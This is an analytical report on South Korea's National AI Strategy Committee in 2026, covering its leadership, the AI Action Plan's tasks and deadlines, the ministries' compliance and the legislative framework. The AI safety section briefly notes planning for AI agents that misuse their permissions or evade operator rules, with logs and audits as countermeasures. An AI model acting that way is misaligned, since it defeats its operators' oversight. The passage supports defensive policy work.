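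Two departures strained the arrangement in the spring of 2026. Ha, then the senior secretary, left in April to run in a parliamentary by-election, and Lim resigned as vice chair on 12 May to run in another, in Gwangju. Two days later the Committee announced that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, would also serve as vice chair. It cited his knowledge of AI and the need for continuity, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), whose English version gets his name wrong.

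Bae's double role weakened the Committee's independence. His ministry drafts the master plan and carries out much of it, and he now ran the daily work of the body that checks the results. His first task as vice chair was to chair a review of how ministries, including his own, were carrying out the Action Plan. The Committee had already adopted the plan in February, so he did not have to steer his own ministry's draft through a vote. But the full-time vice chair from outside government, one of the main improvements of the September decree, had lasted eight months.

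The double appointment did not satisfy critics. In July Yoo Seon-hee (2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가* ("They call for a top-three AI power, but when will they appoint a commander?"), complained that the control tower had gone more than two months without anyone in command. In August Park Jong-jin (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* ("Korea's AI leadership gap"), reported similar worries among companies and academics. Park also noted that MSIT had meanwhile gone ahead with building the computing centre and started a project to bring AI to the whole population. These large programmes moved forward without a full-time vice chair, which suggests that the ministry was directing more of the work than the committee's "control tower" label implies.

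The Committee has ways to press the ministries. At the meeting Bae chaired in May, members discussed how to use AI indicators in the government's annual assessment of each ministry, which would give a poor report some consequences. But the Committee still depends on the ministries for experienced people. In September 2026 the government moved Kim Kyung-man to a senior working-level post at the Committee to strengthen coordination, ZDNet Korea reported. Kim had run major AI programmes and, four months earlier, had presented the amendment to the enforcement decree as MSIT's head of AI policy.

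## The first master plan and its execution in 2026

On 25 February 2026, five weeks after the AI Basic Act took effect, the Committee held its second plenary meeting and adopted the Korea AI Action Plan. The cover also titles it the AI master plan for 2026 to 2028 and lists the Committee and MSIT as joint publishers. The vote set the government's AI strategy and met the Act's requirement for a national plan every three years.

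### From outline to vote

Article 6 leaves the drafting of the master plan to MSIT, but the Committee led work on the first one, starting in September 2025, before the Act applied. At the launch on 8 September, it set out three policy axes and 12 fields. Eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups then held about 100 meetings in three months. Members also debated the text overnight, and the Chief AI Officer council discussed it, before a draft was ready in November.

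The Committee presented its work to journalists on 15 December and to 330 organisations on 30 December. It also collected 559 public comments and negotiated changes with the ministries, according to Digital Today.

This way of working gave the private members far more influence than Article 6 guarantees, because they helped choose the options as well as vote on them. Under the Act, one body examines another's draft, but in February the Committee was largely approving its own work, which weakened the vote as a check.

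### What the plan asks of the ministries

The first axis of the Action Plan is an "innovation ecosystem" of chips, data, talent, models and lighter regulation. The second is the use of AI across industry, government, the regions, culture and defence. The third is a "global AI basic society", which covers AI in welfare, work and education at home, and cooperation abroad. The axes are divided into 99 tasks, which contain 326 policy recommendations. A typical recommendation specifies a ministry, a piece of work and the quarter when it is due.

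The Committee made MSIT the lead on 121 of the recommendations, more than a third. It assigned 32 to the education ministry, 31 to the industry ministry, 25 to the interior ministry, 23 to the defence ministry and nine to itself.

| Deadline | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 81 | 24.8% |
| Rest of 2026 | 185 | 56.7% |
| 2027 or later | 60 | 18.4% |

About four-fifths of the three-year plan was due in its first year, and the ministries had less than five weeks after the vote to finish the first 81 items. Their vice ministers had discussed the draft the previous autumn and some of the work had already begun, so the timetable was less demanding than it looks.

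Under the plan, MSIT is to obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028, although the plan's background section gives the government's existing goal as 2030. MSIT is also to have a competitive Korean general-purpose model by the end of 2027, which government AI projects would then use by default. A national "superintelligence" institute, whose work is to include artificial general intelligence, is due by the end of 2026. The industry ministry is to plan how Korea can raise its share of the world market for system chips (which process data rather than store it) from about 3 percent to 10 percent by 2030.

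Many of the early deadlines, however, are for writing a plan. The industry ministry had until March 2026 to produce a strategy for AI in manufacturing, but its goals, including a 40 percent adoption rate for autonomous manufacturing, are for 2030. A ministry can therefore meet its deadline by publishing a strategy years before anyone knows whether it worked.

### AI safety and the Committee's view of its own law

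The last of the 99 tasks is devoted to AI safety. MSIT and the AI Safety Institute have until the end of 2026 to plan research on the safety of advanced AI and a system for testing models throughout their life cycle. The institute is also to lead work on a safety framework compatible with other countries' rules and do joint research with its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The foreign ministry is to promote international safety norms through bodies such as the OECD and the G7.

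Other safety measures appear under cybersecurity. MSIT and the Personal Information Protection Commission must plan by the end of 2026 for AI agents that malfunction, misuse their permissions or get around the rules their operators set. A note to the plan suggests activity logs, approval of permissions and later audits. By mid-2027, the National Intelligence Service is to organise attacks by outside specialists on public-sector AI systems to find their weaknesses ("red teaming"). It must also prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse, but the plan sets no deadline for this. The agency may help with private-sector AI security only when the responsible ministry asks.

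These are mostly commitments to research, plan and test, and none sets a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop. The recommendation for the superintelligence institute covers staff, money, independence and legislation but does not mention safety, which is a strange omission given the institute's subject.

In task 34 of the first plan under the AI Basic Act, the Committee welcomed the Act's chapters on promotion but found its regulatory provisions, and the draft rules under them, insufficiently clear, fair and practicable. It had first considered delaying the Act, but proposed amending parts of it later as a second-best option because of constraints such as the need to negotiate with the Assembly.

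MSIT was to form a group by mid-2026 to prepare amendments to the AI Basic Act. One would have the Act protect the people an AI system affects, rather than its "users". This would strengthen the law by covering people such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. Other amendments would ease or clarify developers' duties. The Committee also wanted nine ministries and regulators, including those for health, transport and nuclear safety, to update their own laws for AI. MSIT would then remove the overlapping duties from the AI Basic Act. This partly meets the request ITIF made in 2025, when it warned against central rules that override specialist regulators.

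### One reform, step by step

Task 8, on AI and data governance, is a good test of how the Committee and the ministries share work. Three Acts cover public and private data. Four committees supervise the field or settle disputes, and each public body has one officer for releasing data and another for using it in administration. The president's senior secretary for AI had been acting as national chief data officer as well as chief AI officer, but had no legal powers for the data role. The country had no chief technology officer.

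The Committee gave itself the first step and passed the next two to a group of ministries led by MSIT.

| Step | Responsible | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan dividing the roles of the three chief officers | The Committee | End of June | Absent from the results announced in September |
| Implementation plan | MSIT, with the interior and industry ministries and the national data office | End of September | No announced result |
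| Government bill | The same ministries | End of December | Deadline still open |

Until the law changes, MSIT is also supposed to run a chief technology officer system under a new presidential decree.

The Cabinet carried out one part of the reform on 10 February, two weeks before the Committee adopted the plan, by naming the head of the national data office, formerly Statistics Korea, as chief data officer. Progress on the rest is harder to trace. The Committee announced its first-year results on 8 September, and two detailed reports cover them: Kim Dong-won (2026), in *국가AI전략위 출범 1주년…국민·기업 체감할 성과 만든다* ("The National AI Strategy Committee turns one"), and Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*. The results include guidelines for converting government documents into file formats that AI can read, but not the overall governance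 plan. Since the Committee listed something as minor as file-format guidelines, it would probably have listed a finished reform of the whole system, so the first step was most likely late.

The agenda for the Committee's November meeting included an interior ministry report on a "data pipeline" to connect information that ministries hold separately. Officials were therefore already linking the data, although it was apparently still undecided who should be in charge of it.

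### Training AI on copyrighted works

The hardest dispute in the plan was over the use of books, news, music and images to train AI. Korea's Copyright Act permits fair use, but the criteria are vague, so a developer must either negotiate with each rights holder or risk a lawsuit. Small companies can least afford either. Creators want developers to get their consent and pay them. The same issue had already divided the ministries in December 2024.

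The Committee held an open meeting with associations and other organisations on 15 January 2026. The adopted text treats works differently depending on whether a market for them already exists:

- Where rights holders already sell licences, as in news, publishing and broadcasting, the government will encourage more trade.
- Where no such market exists, it will help creators mark their work as closed to AI training. Developers may use unmarked works first and pay later.
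- For models with a large public benefit, such as the national foundation model, the government wants the existing fair use rule to work in practice.

Developers would also have to keep their training data and outline what it contains, which would give the culture ministry part of what it wanted in 2024.

The task's background section still favours developers, describing a copyright exception for collecting and analysing web data as the desirable final outcome. The recommendations are more cautious. The culture ministry had until June to propose reforms that respect creators who want to be asked first, and until September to get a bill to the Assembly. MSIT has until December to prepare a separate bill for models that serve the public interest, and it must take account of the progress of the culture ministry's bill. Both ministries must first secure "sufficient agreement" between AI companies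 and creators.

That condition lets creators slow the reform down, but it does not give them a veto, because the plan does not specify who decides when agreement is sufficient. The Committee gave each of the two ministries a bill instead of choosing between them. The plenary vote therefore set a procedure for settling the dispute but did not settle it. According to Digital Today, the Committee and the ministers for science and culture agreed on four core tasks only when they met on 26 February, the day after the vote.

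Neither Kim nor Money Today mentions a copyright reform among the September results, although the first deadline had passed more than two months earlier.

### Which deadlines the ministries met

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the Committee itself, which published its first account shortly after Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, became vice chair in May. By then it had grown to ten subcommittees and two special committees, and had held about 300 subcommittee meetings, four meetings of the Chief AI Officer council and two plenary meetings. These figures show that the Committee was busy, but they don't measure its results.

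A better test is to compare the deadlines in the plan with the Committee's reports of what it and the ministries had finished.

| Recommendation | Lead body | Deadline in 2026 | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for reporting security flaws | The Committee | March | Announced on 25 February |
| "K-Moonshot" strategy for AI in science | MSIT | March | Completed in February |
| National science AI institute | MSIT | March | Still preparing to open in September |
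| Manufacturing AI 2030 strategy | Industry ministry | March | Completed by September |
| Plan for growing a humanoid robot industry | Industry ministry | March | Completed by September |
| Plan to combine ministries' AI training schemes | The Committee | June | Related work under way in September |
| Joint governance system for AI standards | The Committee | September | Begun by early September |

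The ministries completed strategies, while the science institute, which needed staff and a building, was at least five months late. The Committee now calls the institute a research centre, but it appears to be the same project. The reports do not give exact dates for the two industry strategies, so those may also have been late.

Seven items out of 326 are too few to establish a rate of compliance, and neither Kim nor Money Today reports how many recommendations the ministries had completed on time. The Committee's contribution is also hard to judge, because in many cases it said only that it had "supported" a ministry's work. For example, MSIT would probably have written a science strategy without the Committee.

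Some results go beyond documents. The government planned to build 134 backup systems during 2026 for sites including the Daejeon data centre that caught fire. The defence ministry compiled a catalogue of its data and shared it with AI and arms companies on a trial basis. A special Act on AI data centres, due to take effect in March 2027, includes incentives to build outside the Seoul region. The Committee says it proposed these incentives.

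Independent assessments are fewer, and most concern single projects or leadership, as with the summer's complaints about the vacancy. According to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026), by August critics were also asking whether MSIT was evaluating the national foundation models properly, how the government would use the winners, and whether any of them could compete with the best foreign systems. These doubts also matter because other parts of the plan depend on the project. For example, the health ministry is supposed to base a medical model on the national one.

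The official account and the criticism can both be true. Ministries can deliver most of their strategies on schedule while the foundation model, which other parts of the plan rely on, remains in doubt. A count of completed recommendations would give each strategy the same weight as the model.

### A new vice chair and his means of pressure

The Committee had no full-time vice chair from 12 May, when Lim Moon-young resigned, until 30 August, when the government appointed Ha Jeong-woo. The vacancy covered the June deadlines and most of the third quarter. Lim had by then won a seat in the National Assembly. Ha was returning to AI policy after four months away, during which he lost a by-election. He had previously led an AI centre at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver. His new post has the rank of minister.

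Ha told reporters that the Committee had so far concentrated on strategy and now had to produce "results that people can actually feel". He promised to settle disputes between ministries and speed up permits for data centres. He also wanted the Committee's experts to review whether the foundation model project was still viable. He argued that Korea needed its own models because foreign ones could become unavailable, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when the United States imposed export controls in June.

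According to ZDNet Korea, he said ministries could be made to act by evaluating their AI policies and reviewing their AI budgets. The Action Plan had already called for a clear evaluation at each milestone, with rewards for success. Its suggested criteria include how well a ministry works with others and whether the public notices any difference.

The Committee has better information for its budget review than its predecessor had. On 4 March it published a combined list of the government's AI spending, covering 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies and totaling 9.9 trillion won (about $7 billion). With that list it can find duplicate projects and compare what a ministry spends with what it has delivered. But the review affects budgets only if the budget ministry acts on it, and the Committee has not announced a case in which a ministry lost funding for missing a deadline.

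Ha said the presidential office would handle long-term planning and monitor how policies were carried out, according to *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026). But the September 2025 decree had given the Committee the job of checking on the ministries. If the president's staff now do the monitoring, the Committee's evaluations will matter mainly when those staff agree with them.

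### The November plenary

The Committee held its third plenary meeting on 6 November, more than eight months after the second. Ha chaired it instead of the president, and about 60 people attended. The agenda included the interior ministry's data pipeline and a defence ministry plan to develop and run military AI without relying on foreign suppliers. The two main decisions concerned legislation and the Committee's organisation.

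A common approach to legislation was easy to justify, because so many AI bills were being proposed that a company could easily end up with several overlapping sets of duties. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* ("AI legislative framework gives priority to the Basic Act") that the current Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous one. That is more than four times as many a month.

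The Committee responded with a framework that sorts AI laws into four areas: development, use in other industries, safety and trust, and the prevention of misuse. It also sets four directions for new legislation:

- build on the AI Basic Act;
- fill gaps in the law on defence and national security;
- make obligations predictable for businesses;
- respond at once when AI causes harm.

Ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. In the Action Plan, however, the Committee had backed new Acts on research data, biological data and military AI, and had suggested a special AI Act as one way to settle the copyright question. The military AI Act fits the framework's second direction, but the others now need a better justification.

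The framework is part of the work on coordinating AI laws that the plan had scheduled for the first quarter. A legal task force, which the Committee had promised at its February plenary, prepared the text. The framework should help ministries avoid contradicting one another, but it cannot bind the Assembly, whose members can still introduce their own bills.

The Committee also voted to create seven task forces for its main projects. Since the spring, the government had grouped its largest AI programmes into three "mega" and seven "seed" projects, and Ha wanted to organise the Committee around projects and results. This is sensible, since a small staff cannot follow 326 recommendations closely, but ministries may treat everything outside the ten projects as optional.

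In September the Committee said it would update the Action Plan to keep up with changes in AI. ZDNet Korea's preview of the November agenda did not include a revised plan. A substantial revision would need another vote under Article 6, so the original deadlines stand until that vote.

A task force on international cooperation, led by Ha, met for the first time on 2 December, according to Kim (2026), *국가AI전략위, 글로벌 AI 협력 TF 출범…해외시장·기술주권 확보 추진* ("National AI Strategy Committee launches task force on global AI cooperation"). It brings together 14 Committee members and seven ministries, and will match Korean technology with the needs of partner countries in six fields, including AI safety. MSIT and the foreign ministry presented the proposals at the meeting. The group will also draw up rules on how much technology Korean partners may disclose abroad, and the government intends to take its ideas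 to the G20 and the Geneva AI summit in 2027.
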